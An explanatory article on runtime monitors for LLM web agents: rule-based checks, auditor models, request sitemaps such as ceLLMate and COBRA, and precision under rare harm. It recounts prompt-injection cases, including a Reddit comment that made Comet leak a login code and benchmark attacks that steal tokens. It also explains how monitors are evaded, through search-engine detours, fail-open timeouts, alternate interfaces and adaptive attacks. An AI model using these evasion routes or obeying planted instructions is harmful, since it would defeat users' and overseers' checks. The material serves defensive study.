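# Runtime monitors for LLM web agents: rule-based checks, auditor models and how they fail

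## How a web agent acts and where a monitor sits

A web agent is a language model that carries out a user's task by reading web pages and clicking, typing and moving between pages in a browser. Agents built into browsers or browser extensions include OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Google's Gemini in Chrome and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. A runtime monitor is a component outside the agent that checks what the agent reads, or what it is about to do, while the task is running. It can allow a step, block it or escalate it to a person. Some monitors apply fixed rules, while others use a second language model, called an auditor model, guardrail, judge or critic.

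Monitors exist because the agent reads text written by strangers while it has access to the user's accounts. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls a planning model that reads untrusted web content "inherently vulnerable" to instructions planted there. Google trains Gemini against known attacks of this kind and also puts checks outside the model.

### One cycle of a shopping task

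Suppose a user asks for a plain blue T-shirt, size medium, for under 20 dollars. The agent's software opens a shop's website and captures the current page. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the forms this capture can take. It may be the raw HTML, the code from which the browser draws the page. It may be the accessibility tree, the browser's structured text list of the page's elements with their roles and labels, such as a button labeled "Add to cart". Or it may be a screenshot, often with a numbered box around everything clickable. Many agents combine several of these.

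The model receives the capture together with the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and, in some designs, a list of its earlier actions. In the notation of Liu and colleagues,

$a_t = f(o_t, p_u, p_s, H_t)$

where $o_t$ is the observation of the page at step $t$, $p_u$ the user's request, $p_s$ the standing instructions, $H_t$ the history and $a_t$ the action that comes out. An action is a function name with arguments: click on element 41, type "blue t-shirt" into element 12. The browser executes it, the website changes state, and the software captures a new observation for the next round. Searching, opening a product, choosing a size and filling the cart might take twenty such rounds. In Google's own illustration of a T-shirt purchase, the agent stops at the payment page and asks the user to take over.

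The agent acts in the user's logged-in session. When it clicks "Place order", the shop's server receives a request from the user's account, and the request may contain nothing to show that a machine made the click. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as ambient authority, meaning the agent can do whatever the logged-in user can do, whether or not the task calls for it.

Most steps a web agent takes carry little risk. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) sorts web actions into three levels of risk. Using the search bar is safe, adding an item to the cart is low risk because the user can remove it, and an action with significant or irreversible consequences is high risk. A purchase can easily be high risk. At nearly every step, therefore, a monitor should do nothing.

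### Injected instructions and plain mistakes

Prompt injection is text placed in content the agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. On a shopping site, the attacker could be the site's owner, a seller with a product listing or a customer with a review. In the formula above, the attacker changes $o_t$ to some $o_t'$, and the model returns an action the attacker chose. That action can lead to another page the attacker influences, and the attack can continue this way for several steps. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that web agents are especially exposed because they process arbitrary content from across the web and the attacker needs no access to the agent.

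On 25 July 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported to Perplexity that a comment on a Reddit post could redirect the agent in its Comet browser when the user had asked only for a summary of the page. In the demonstration Chaikin and Sahib describe in *Agentic Browser Security*, the agent sent the attacker the user's email address and a one-time login code from the user's mailbox, which was enough to take over the user's Perplexity account. The user did nothing after asking for the summary. Perplexity had a first fix in place within two days, but it was incomplete. The researchers believed the vulnerability was fixed when they published on 20 August, but later added that it was not fully fixed.

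More than one vendor's browser had this weakness. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. They carried out a complete cross-site data theft on ChatGPT Atlas, and found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the same attack if an injection succeeded. Browsers normally stop one site from reading another's content, but an agent that can see both may carry content across, so the protection is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection.

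Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. Zheng and colleagues mention agents that hallucinate an action, or that intend the right action but select the wrong element of the page. They also describe a tendency to focus on the task and overlook side effects. On a legitimate website, an agent might click "Buy now" when it meant to click "Add to cart" and spend the user's money.

A monitor needs different evidence to detect injections and mistakes. An injection leaves planted instructions on the page for a monitor to find, but the resulting action may not look odd. If a seller's text steers the agent towards the seller's own T-shirt, the agent still buys a T-shirt, as the user asked. With a mistake, only the action is wrong, so a monitor that looks for planted instructions will never catch it. Unlike mistakes, injections also change in response to the monitor, because attackers revise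 the ones that fail.

### The page, the action and the request

The earliest place to attach a monitor is the page, before the agent reads it. A page detector is a model that checks the page, rather than the agent's actions, for injected instructions. Products do not always make the agent wait for the result. According to Parker, Chrome's classifier runs in parallel with the planning model and stops actions based on content it has flagged.

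A page detector also has to examine the same capture of the page as the agent. Liu and colleagues catalogue six attacks, one of which works through product images and their captions. By their classification, it does not affect the accessibility tree, so a scan of the tree alone would miss it. A cruder check considers only where the content comes from. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally models a monitor of this kind, which allows or denies each read based on the source the agent requests, without seeing the text.

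A monitor can also sit further along and check the proposed action after the model has chosen it and before the browser carries it out. It can catch a bad purchase whether an attacker or a mistake caused it. But an action such as "click on element 41" can't be judged without the page. The same click may open an email or delete it, as Meng and colleagues observe, which makes rules on clicks hard to write. If the monitor reads the page to find out what a click does, it takes in text that an attacker may have written to influence it.

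The last place a monitor can sit is the network. After the click, the browser sends the shop's server an HTTP request, the message that places the order. Meng and colleagues attach their monitor here because, they reason, every operation with side effects ends in such a request, whichever button or menu led to it. Adding a login key to a GitLab account, for instance, sends a request to one particular address. But someone has to specify what the requests mean on each site. This is also the last chance to stop the order, because the shop has it once the request is sent.

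Wherever it sits, a monitor sometimes gives no verdict because a model call times out or the answer is garbled. The system fails open if it then lets the action through, and fails closed if it blocks the action. This choice can matter as much as the monitor's accuracy, since an attacker who can cause timeouts in a system that fails open can get actions through without fooling the monitor.

### Rules, scores and written verdicts

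Let $x_t$ be the monitor's input at step $t$, which consists of the proposed action and as much of the user's request, the page, its address and the history as the designers provide. A monitor is a function from $x_t$ to a verdict. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) defines a monitor more generally as any program that computes a chosen property of the system's inputs and outputs so far. Running the same program afterwards over each successive stretch of a stored log gives an audit, which comes too late to prevent the logged actions.

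A monitor needs memory to enforce some properties, such as "at most one order per task". The monitor in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* therefore keeps a state that its decisions can update. In that paper's model, the agent receives no feedback beyond whether its call went through, whereas Chrome's action checker returns feedback that the planning model can use to try something else. A policy determines what the verdict should be by stating, in ordinary language or in code, what the agent may or may not do.

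A rule-based monitor first extracts features $\phi(x)$ from the action and its context, such as the type of action, the button's label, the page's address or the order total. It then applies fixed conditions $R$ to them:

$M(x) = R(\phi(x))$

One such rule is "block if the action submits an order and the total exceeds 20 dollars." No model runs at decision time, two steps with the same features always get the same verdict, and an engineer can trace any verdict to the condition behind it. The monitor can't check anything that $\phi$ leaves out, so if the total excludes shipping, the rule ignores shipping too.

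A classifier computes a score $s(x)$ and flags the step when the score reaches a threshold: $s(x) \ge \theta$. *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for tool-using agents in general, for example, represents an agent's plan as nine numbers, including the number of steps, the estimated cost and whether any step is irreversible. A logistic regression multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and maps the sum to a score between 0 and 1. *NEXUS* applies its rules before the score, and two critical rule violations block the plan regardless of the score. Lowering the threshold makes a classifier catch more harmful steps but also stop more harmless ones.

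An auditor model takes $x$ and the policy as a prompt, writes an analysis $r$, and then produces a verdict $y$ that depends on what it has just written:

$r \sim p(r \mid x, \text{policy}), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid x, \text{policy}, r)$

In Zheng and colleagues' prompted version, the model works out the state of the page, predicts what the action would do and then assigns one of the three risk labels. The user decides which labels should stop the agent. Their fine-tuned versions skip the analysis and return only the label, because the training data contained no written reasoning. The distinction between auditors and classifiers is therefore loose, and a prompted auditor can also be made to produce a score. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, did this by reading off the probability the model gave to the word "true" in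 its conclusion. Because an auditor can read ordinary language, it can judge cases that no feature list anticipated.

### Recall, false alarms and rare harm

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Neither depends on how common harm is. A third quantity, precision, does: it is the share of flagged cases that really are harmful. With $\pi$ for the proportion of harmful cases, $r$ now for recall and $q$ for the false positive rate,

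$\text{precision} = \dfrac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) q}$

Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, and it usually describes the agent and its defences together. For the six attacks in their catalogue, Liu and colleagues cite peak success rates from 67% to 100%. If an attack works 70% of the time on a bare agent, adding a monitor that has 95% recall and blocks whatever it flags would reduce that to 3.5%, provided the monitor's misses fall at random. They don't in an adaptive attack, where the attacker revises the attempt in response to how the defence behaves and so in effect searches for the misses. For this reason, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of injection detectors, treats its own detection rates as upper bounds. The same caution doesn't apply to its false positive rates, because harmless pages don't change in response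 to the detector.

If a web agent takes 10,000 steps, 10 of them harmful, a monitor with 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate will flag, on average, 9.5 of the harmful steps and about 200 of the harmless ones. That is about 21 false alarms for each true one, a precision of 4.5%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless steps, the same monitor would have a precision of 98%. Accuracy is also a poor guide, since a monitor that never flags anything would be right on 99.9% of the agent's steps.

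Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces this argument to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson on detecting intruders in computer networks, and complains that the field still has no clear idea of how low the false alarm rate must be. Research on agents also tends to neglect base rates. Abbasi and colleagues looked at eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. When they assumed that 2% of sessions contained a successful attack, one trained detector with respectable overall scores raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. An auditor model with its released decision rule did slightly better, with a precision of 0.096, or roughly nine false alerts per true one. These detectors scored whole sessions after the fact, and the assumed 2% is twenty times the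 rate in the example above.

The one-in-a-thousand figure is illustrative, not measured. Google searched an archive of the public web for known injection patterns, and its results suggest that most pages containing them are harmless. Many of the hits from a simple search were research papers and blog posts about prompt injection. The malicious ones were mostly unsophisticated, though they increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out most social media.

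Users care about how often the monitor interrupts a harmless task. If each step carries a 2% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over a 20-step task is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. The table holds recall at 95% and varies only the false positive rate.

| False positive rate per step | False alarms in 10,000 steps | Precision | Chance of a false alarm in a harmless 20-step task |
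|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 4.5% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 16% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 49% | 2% |

In practice, recall would drop as the threshold rose, so the lower rows overstate the monitor's performance. *Passing the Test You Trained On* therefore recommends reporting detection at a fixed, low false positive rate, because recall alone doesn't show how many harmless steps the monitor stopped. Even at 95% recall, a monitor misses one risky action in twenty, which Zheng and colleagues consider intolerable where money or legal commitments are involved.

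The weakest assumption behind the 33% figure is that false alarms are independent. They probably cluster, because a rule that misfires on one shop's checkout button will misfire there every time. If they clustered completely, each harmless task would have a false alarm either at every step or at none. Only 2% of harmless tasks would then be affected, but the users running them would hardly get anything done.

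## Rules on clicks, page elements and network requests

It is hard to base a rule-based monitor's rules on a web agent's actions, because many of those actions are clicks, and a click has no fixed meaning. Meng and colleagues imagine a rule that lets the agent click only at the point (246, 1023). The page element at that point depends on the website, the current state of the page and the size of the screen.

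The user's wishes concern orders and messages, but the monitor receives only coordinates and keystrokes, a problem called the semantic gap. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) traces the gap to missing layers. In an ordinary computer, the operating system controls which files a browser may write and the browser controls which cookies go to which website, so each rule can be enforced at the layer where its terms have meaning. An agent turns a request in ordinary language directly into low-level actions, with no layer in between.

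Forbidding one kind of action doesn't help much when other actions have the same result. In an attack on OpenAI's Operator, an early web agent, text in a public GitHub issue sent the agent to the user's logged-in account on Hacker News, a discussion site, to collect the user's private email address for the attacker. A monitor might refuse any command to navigate to Hacker News. When Meng and colleagues tried such a restriction with Browser Use, an open-source agent framework, the agent could still search for the site on DuckDuckGo and click the result. Whoever writes such rules would have to anticipate every series of clicks that leads to the site.

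### Rules on tool calls

The software around a web agent gives the model a fixed list of tools, such as click, type and navigate, and the simplest rules apply to calls to these tools. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes Progent, a policy language that applies such rules to agents in general. A developer lists the tools the agent may call and can attach conditions to their arguments, for instance by limiting an email tool to certain recipients. This rule is meaningful because the tool only sends email.

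*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the software running a browser agent can't predict what a click will do, because the page's scripts and the website's servers determine the result. Letting every click through gives no protection, but treating them all as dangerous means constantly asking the user for approval.

Some rules that look only at a tool's name are still useful. Zverev and colleagues always allow tools that only observe the browser, such as taking a snapshot of the page, and always block tools that run arbitrary code. For clicks, they need more than the tool's name, because their decision depends on which site the click targets and whether untrusted text could have influenced the agent. In *Building Browser Agents*, a report on a year of running a browser agent in production, Vardanyan (2025) removes the click and type tools altogether for simple jobs.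 An agent that only summarizes articles can then do little damage, but it also can't do tasks that need those tools, such as making a purchase.

### Labels, selectors and domain lists

If the agent works from the accessibility tree, its clicks refer to elements instead of coordinates, so a monitor can look up an element's label before the click happens. In Vardanyan's keyword rule, the code that carries out clicks refuses any element whose label contains a word such as "refund", "delete", "transfer" or "password" unless the user has explicitly confirmed the action. The code applies this rule even if an injection has persuaded the agent to try the click.

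The element also has to be the one the agent meant. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average of 6.51 seconds between an agent's observation and its action on a set of desktop tasks, long enough for the screen to change. In Vardanyan's example, element 10 is a "Cancel" button in one capture of the page and a "Delete" button in the next. His agent's references therefore include the capture number. The reference 1:10 means element 10 in capture 1, and the click fails if the current capture has a different number. Xu compares the screen with the earlier observation immediately before each click. This check intercepted all 180 attacks in one set of trials, although those attacks used notifications and window switching and did not alter a web page.

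Keyword rules are easy to write, but they can miss actions they should catch and flag harmless ones. A button labeled "Remove" would get past a rule that looks for "delete", while a link to the shop's refund policy would trigger one that looks for "refund". Google Sheets, Figma and Canva draw most of their interface on a canvas, which the browser treats as a single picture, so the accessibility tree contains no separate buttons for a rule to check. On such pages, Vardanyan's agent can use a vision model to find and label the buttons, but the rule then depends on the accuracy of those labels. He reports no recall or false positive rate for the keyword rule.

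Another approach is to work out in advance what each button does. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) describes a system in which a language model searches an app's source code for the functions each button runs and records the button's identifier. The monitor can later match a click's coordinates to a button, and the button to its function and policy. This requires the app's source code, and for most websites, outsiders can get only the code that runs in the browser.

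Sharma and Grossman write their rules with selectors, patterns that pick out elements of a page by properties such as their type, identifier or text. A configuration file for each page links selectors to permissions. In their file for Outlook Calendar, the agent needs one permission to see a given month's events and another to use the "New event" button. Their system covers up whatever the agent has no permission for before the agent captures the page, so an agent with permission only for June gets a blocked-out calendar when it turns to July.

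They wrote the Outlook file without any help from Microsoft, which shows that outsiders can produce such rules. Keeping the rules working is harder, because many sites randomize their identifiers to deter scraping and a redesign can leave the file out of date. Elements that match no selector need no permission, so if a redesign changes the text of the "New event" button, the agent can click it without permission. The permissions also cannot yet include comparisons. To allow checkout only below 200 dollars, a developer would have to define "checkout" and "checkout under 200 dollars" separately.

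A domain allowlist is much coarser and much easier to maintain. If an agent's job is to copy customer records into Salesforce, Vardanyan argues, its network access should be limited to Salesforce and the source of the records. This also prevents the detour through a search engine, since the restriction applies to the connection, whichever click caused it. However, the allowlist has to be strictly enforced. Playwright, the browser automation software on which many agents run, has settings for allowed and blocked origins, but its *Networking and Security* page warns that Playwright is not a secure sandbox. A documentation page hosted by Mintlify adds that the origin filter does not affect redirects, so an allowed address could forward the browser to a forbidden one. Even a strict allowlist can't distinguish between actions on the same domain, such as looking at shirts and paying for them.

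### Naming what each request does

To tell those two apart, a monitor can check the requests the browser sends, if it can read their contents. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system for controlling software engineering agents, forces all outside traffic through a proxy, a program that relays requests and can check the method, web address and body of each one. It does this because, at the level of the operating system, a network connection shows only an address and a port number, and its content is usually encrypted, so installing a software package looks the same as sending stolen data to an attacker.

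ceLLMate, the system of Meng and colleagues, makes this kind of check inside the browser. It is a Chrome extension that intercepts every HTTP request from the agent's session, whatever agent the user has chosen. A firewall outside the browser would be harder to circumvent but coarser, and might interfere with other programs. Building the check into the browser itself would give the strongest guarantee, but then someone would have to maintain a modified browser. The extension is easy to install, though it protects the user only if no other extension tampers with the requests and the agent can't change the browser's settings.

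A request on its own is just an address with some data attached. Meng and colleagues interpret requests using an agent sitemap, a file that lists a website's security-relevant requests and names what each one does. In their partial sitemap for Amazon, a GET request (which asks for data) to the cart's address is "ViewCart", a POST request (which submits data) to the cart is "UpdateCart", and a POST request to a certain checkout address is "PlaceOrder". Each entry also has a plain-language description and, if a rule needs a value such as the order total, instructions for finding it.

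The website's own developers are the natural choice to write the file, which they would publish at a standard address. Meng and colleagues wrote one by hand for GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code. GitLab's public source code already links each address to the function that handles it, and they used these links to build a sitemap of 51 project operations.

Each policy refers to one or more of the named actions and has the effect allow, deny or condition. A condition policy runs a short function when the request is made and lets the request through only if the check passes. The policies for a site must form a partial order according to the actions they permit, so that when two of them cover the same action, the software can determine which permits less.

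By default, ceLLMate blocks requests to websites unrelated to the task. If a sitemap entry is missing or wrong, however, the agent falls back to whatever protection it already had, so an operation the developers forgot to list can fail open.

### A purchase capped at 50 dollars

Suppose the user asks the agent to view the Amazon cart and check out if the total is under 50 dollars. ceLLMate activates two policies, one that allows viewing the cart and one that allows an order up to a maximum amount, which it sets to 50. When the agent opens the cart, the browser's request matches "ViewCart" and goes through. When the agent clicks the order button, the request matches "PlaceOrder" and the extension runs the condition

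$\text{total} \le 50$

The ready-made policy uses "less than or equal to", so a cart of exactly 50 dollars would pass, although the user said "under". A more serious problem is that the policy depends on the total, which on Amazon appears only on the page. The sitemap entry therefore includes a selector for the total, and a script that ceLLMate adds to the checkout page monitors that element and sends its value to the extension. In the published example, the selector picks out the fourth line of the order summary. If Amazon inserted a discount line above it, the same selector would return a different amount. Meng and colleagues recommend that developers give the total a permanent identifier, so that the selector would still find it after such changes.

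The checkout page disappears before the browser sends the order, so the extension has to keep a copy of the last value it received, which can be out of date. If the cart holds one shirt for 30 dollars and the agent changes the quantity to two and immediately places the order, the page may still show 30 dollars when the extension checks it, and the 60-dollar order passes. Amazon prevents this by disabling the checkout button until the new total is in place, but a general solution requires every site to do the same. As a stopgap, Meng and colleagues put a small program between the agent and the browser that slows down rapid changes to give the page time to update.

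Even with a correct total, the condition limits each order and not the agent's spending. The agent could check out two carts of 49 dollars each and spend 98. To prevent this, ceLLMate can count the requests that match an action and supply the count to the policy. With $n$ for the number of earlier order requests, the condition becomes

$\text{total} \le 50 \ \text{ and } \ n < 1$

The counter is optional, and the user or an administrator has to set the maximum. It counts requests, so an order the shop rejects because the card has expired would presumably still count toward the maximum.

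Other designers are more wary of reading prices from the page. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) present COBRA, which uses a vision model to read the screen. If a checkout request contains only item numbers, COBRA has to take the price from the screen, where the model may confuse the shop's price with a lookalike in an advertisement or customer review. They conclude that COBRA can't reliably enforce a spending cap in that case. ceLLMate avoids this confusion because its selector points to one particular element, as long as whoever wrote the sitemap chose the right one.

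### Choosing policies from the task

In this example, a language model chooses from ready-made policies before the agent starts, so the user doesn't have to write any. The model first lists the websites that the task names. Then, for each site, it receives the task and the site's policies and returns the smallest set that is sufficient for the task, along with any values such as the 50-dollar maximum. Neither step uses text from a web page, so an injection can't influence the choice. The user confirms or corrects the result in a dialog, and after that only the user can change the permissions. A request to "purchase a coffee maker" gets no permissions if it doesn't say where to buy it.

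Meng and colleagues tested this on 209 tasks they adapted from WebBench, a collection of tasks for web agents. They rewrote vague tasks to include realistic limits, and two researchers labeled the smallest set of policies each task needs. The last column of the table covers the 32 retail tasks in which the model also had to fill in values. A task in that column was counted as correct only if both the policies and the values were right.

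| Model | Retail (149 tasks) | Travel (36) | Version control (24) | Retail, policies and values (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.6% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.3% | 97.2% | 100% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.3% | 100% | 95.8% | 96.9% |

Models often left out values that the task only implied. When asked to add a hair dryer to the cart and then change the quantity to three, they tended to omit the quantity for the first step.

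In a separate test of choosing websites, all three models scored 99% or better on tasks that named two or three sites, but GPT-5.1 scored only 93.1% on tasks that named one, usually because it left the site out. If errors in the two steps are independent, GPT-5.1 would start about one in ten single-site retail tasks with the wrong permissions. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

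For safety, the kind of error matters more than the number. Sometimes a model confused two kinds of object. One model, asked to add a sofa costing less than 300 dollars to a wishlist, chose the policy for adding items under a price limit to the cart. Other selections were too narrow, such as permission to create a list but not to rename it, which kept the agent from finishing the task. Overly broad selections are the dangerous ones, because an injection can use any permission the agent has. One cause was a policy description that left it unclear whether creating a GitHub repository included optional settings. Meng and colleagues don't report how many errors were of each kind, so the accuracy figures don't show how often a mistake would weaken the monitor.

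### Twelve scripted attacks

To test the blocking itself, Meng and colleagues used WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against web agents. When they reran the benchmark, the attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against the other models they tried, so even a weak defence could score well. They therefore replaced the agent with 12 scripts, one for each of the benchmark's attacker goals on GitLab, that carried out the harmful steps directly. The goals included deleting projects, stealing access tokens and adding the attacker as a collaborator.

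The user's tasks were to comment on an issue and to upvote it. ceLLMate chose the right policies for both tasks and, with those policies active, blocked all 12 scripts.

Because a script does whatever the attacker wants, this result would hold even for an agent that obeyed every instruction it came across. However, each of the 12 goals required an action that the active policy prohibited. A monitor with a correct sitemap and policy should always block such actions, so the test mainly confirms that the extension recognizes the requests and stops them. The scripts didn't search for operations missing from the sitemap, as an adaptive attacker would. The case study also covers only one website and doesn't report how often ceLLMate interrupts legitimate work. The score of 12 out of 12 is therefore good evidence about the mechanism, but it isn't an estimate of recall against real attacks.

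The extension adds little delay. Eleven navigation steps on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without it, averaged over 30 trials. With the extension and a sitemap of 100 entries, they took 14.94 seconds, or 7.25% longer, and with 300 entries 16.02 seconds, or 15% longer. The extension therefore added between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds per step. Vardanyan's agent averaged 6.8 seconds per step in a shopping task he timed, so a user would hardly notice the difference.

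### With and without a sitemap

Few websites publish an agent sitemap today, and Zingrillo and colleagues measured what a monitor loses without one. In COBRA, a planning model writes a complete plan from the user's request before the system reads any page. The plan includes branches for situations that might come up, and the model specifies which requests each branch may make. A modified version of ceLLMate's interceptor enforces these limits. It can restrict individual operations when a sitemap is available (endpoint-level enforcement), but otherwise it can only restrict which hosts the browser contacts, much like a domain allowlist.

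They compared the two on the 21 attacks in WASP, using ceLLMate's sitemaps for GitLab and Reddit.

| Type of attack | Attacks | Blocked at host level | Blocked at endpoint level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to another website | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Forbidden operation on the same website | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Harmful text in a permitted request | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row accounts for the whole difference. If the user asks for a comment on a GitLab issue, the agent must be able to contact GitLab, and an injection can use that access to add a key that lets the attacker into the project. Both requests go to the same host, and only the sitemap distinguishes posting a comment from adding a key. All the legitimate tasks still succeeded with the sitemaps in place.

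A permitted action can also carry the wrong value. In another test, Zingrillo and colleagues ran 26 attacks that changed only a value in the request, not the action or its destination. All 26 succeeded when COBRA did not check values, and none did when it checked them. Checking values requires a more detailed sitemap, because a monitor can't restrict a field that the sitemap doesn't list. Sitemaps take effort to write and check. Software can draft them by crawling a site, but in one test the drafts contained all the operations needed for only 18 of 25 tasks.

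COBRA also limits when a permission applies. ceLLMate's policies stay active for the whole task, so a permission meant for the checkout is available while the agent is still reading reviews. In COBRA, permissions expire when the agent leaves the branch they belong to. Ten attacks that tried to use a permission after its branch had ended all succeeded with expiry switched off and all failed with it on. Across the whole benchmark, COBRA's extra strictness wrongly blocked only 4 of 138 harmless runs, all in tests involving changes of branch or nested branches.

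### Other routes to the same result

Checking requests works only if every harmful action produces a request that the monitor checks. ceLLMate doesn't yet enforce policies on WebSockets, which are connections that some web applications keep open for live updates and that often carry messages in a format private to the site. Agents that control a whole computer can also act through channels other than HTTP, such as the protocol for sending email. Zingrillo and colleagues took 51 attacks from a benchmark for such agents, and 30 of them used non-HTTP channels. COBRA's fixed plan stopped those attacks, which its check on requests could not have caught.

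In *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe how an agent may get around a check on one interface by using another. If a monitor guards the dialog for granting access to a repository, for example, the agent may still be able to make the same change with a typed command. They propose listing every route to an effect and verifying that each one has a check. Their guarantees cover only the listed routes, so any route left off the list remains open.

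A website can avoid much of this difficulty by making the check itself, where the action takes effect. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested attacks in which injected text steered agents into giving a third party access to the user's account or sending account data to an outside address. Without a defence, the unauthorized action went through in all 73 attack runs. Hossen then gave the service a list of the approvals that the user's task authorized, fixed before the agent started. In 70 further attack runs, the agents sent the request every time, but the service always rejected it. The service also accepted the request in all 73 runs in which the user had asked for the action. When the defence was only an instruction telling the model that nothing but the user's task could authorize an approval, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded. The service's check depends on a correct list, and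 current websites have no standard way to obtain one.

### Permitted requests with harmful content

Neither a better sitemap nor a check by the website would have stopped the two WASP attacks in the last row of the table. The user had asked for a comment, and the agent posted one at the right address and in the right field, but with the wrong text. Meng and colleagues left WASP's Reddit attacks out of their case study because most of them aim at phishing or harassment through comments that the agent is allowed to post.

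ceLLMate also doesn't track whether untrusted text influenced a request that the policy allows, as Zverev and colleagues point out. If a listing steers the agent to the seller's own 49-dollar shirt, the purchase therefore gets past both the cap and the counter. The policy would also allow a comment that contains private information from the user's account. A policy can forbid comments, but then the agent can't do what the user asked.

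Tighter policies help when the user can state the acceptable values in advance, such as a particular recipient or product, but nobody can list every acceptable comment or email. Whether a text is harmful depends on its content, so a fixed condition on the request's address and fields can't determine it.

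## What rules cost to write, and having language models write them

Before a monitor can check named requests, someone has to name them and write the policies. Meng and colleagues mapped 51 GitLab operations by hand, which covered part of one website. A company that wants to control a web agent usually starts with only ordinary-language documents, such as a staff handbook, a privacy law or a list of things the agent must never do. It has to work out what the rules must cover, state each rule precisely, keep the rules current and decide what happens when two conflict.

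### Where the time goes

Even a small set of tools can lead to thousands of possible rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) develops a safety policy for MedAgentBench, a collection of 300 tasks in which an agent looks up patient records and orders tests or drugs. The agent had eight tools. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 requirements from a description of the job. An automated hazard analysis, which starts from possible harms and derives rules to prevent them, then produced 5,138 more candidates. Many of these surely overlap, but someone has to check. Hong and colleagues took a random 4% of them and, after more sampling and merging, added 38 requirements to the policy, for a total of 88.

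*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) gives 5 to 8 minutes as the time experienced annotators need to state one atomic rule (a rule with a single obligation) precisely. It compares this with a pipeline in which language models extract the rules.

| Document | Rules | Hours by hand | Hours for the pipeline | Pipeline cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 4.3–6.8 | 0.6–1.2 | $3.50 |
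| NIST AI risk framework profiles | 117 | 9.8–15.6 | 1.0–2.0 | $6.00 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule (US health data) | 77 | 6.4–10.3 | 0.5–1.0 | $4.00 |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard | 140 | 11.7–18.7 | 1.0–3.0 | $6.50 |

Writing rules for the four documents by hand would take between 32 and 51 hours, not counting the time needed to settle disagreements between annotators. Datla and colleagues don't explain how they timed the annotators, so the figure is only a rough guide. It also excludes the work of turning the rules into a working monitor. Each rule is a structured record of who must do what, under which conditions and with which exceptions, and an engineer still has to connect it to something a monitor can observe.

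Precision is hard for people too. Two annotators working on the same passages agreed well on whether a passage contained a rule (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but less well on whom the rule applied to (0.63 on a similar scale).

None of these studies measured how long it takes to keep the rules up to date. Datla and colleagues suggest rerunning the pipeline whenever a document changes, which takes little computing time. But Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, warn that a model may turn the same sentence into different code on different runs, so after each rerun someone may have to check even the rules whose source text hasn't changed. A web agent's rules may also need updating when the websites change.

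People may not notice conflicts in a policy until someone tries to formalize it. Hong and colleagues tried to work out the rules behind CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark for agents that handle customer records. In one task, the agent is supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead counts as qualified. In another, it is supposed to answer almost the same question, and no single rule fits both. Software can find some conflicts. Datla and colleagues can translate their rules into logical constraints and use a solver to look for situations in which one rule requires what another forbids. The policy's owner still has to decide which rule takes precedence.

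### How much of a policy code can enforce

Many policies are too vague to turn into rules. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 61% gave the agent no safety requirements. Another 24% gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. Only seven of the 80 had requirements that someone could verify from the agent's actions.

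They then took two of those seven, added their own policy for MedAgentBench, and asked whether ordinary program code could enforce each requirement. They considered six methods: checking the arguments of a tool call, rejecting output in the wrong format, enforcing an order of steps, tracking where information flows, asking the user through a fixed dialog, and replying from a template.

| Agent | Requirements in scope | Enforceable by code |
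|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Most of the 93 requirements need very little code. For example, before the airline agent cancels a ticket, a check compares the ticket's owner with the user. Only five, all medical, need the more elaborate methods of tracking information or enforcing an order of steps.

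The rest mostly concern tone, made-up information, conversational procedure and common sense. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and what counts as asking is hard to define in code. An engineer could block the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce that rule, but it differs from the original because it would deny compensation to a customer who writes "I want my money back".

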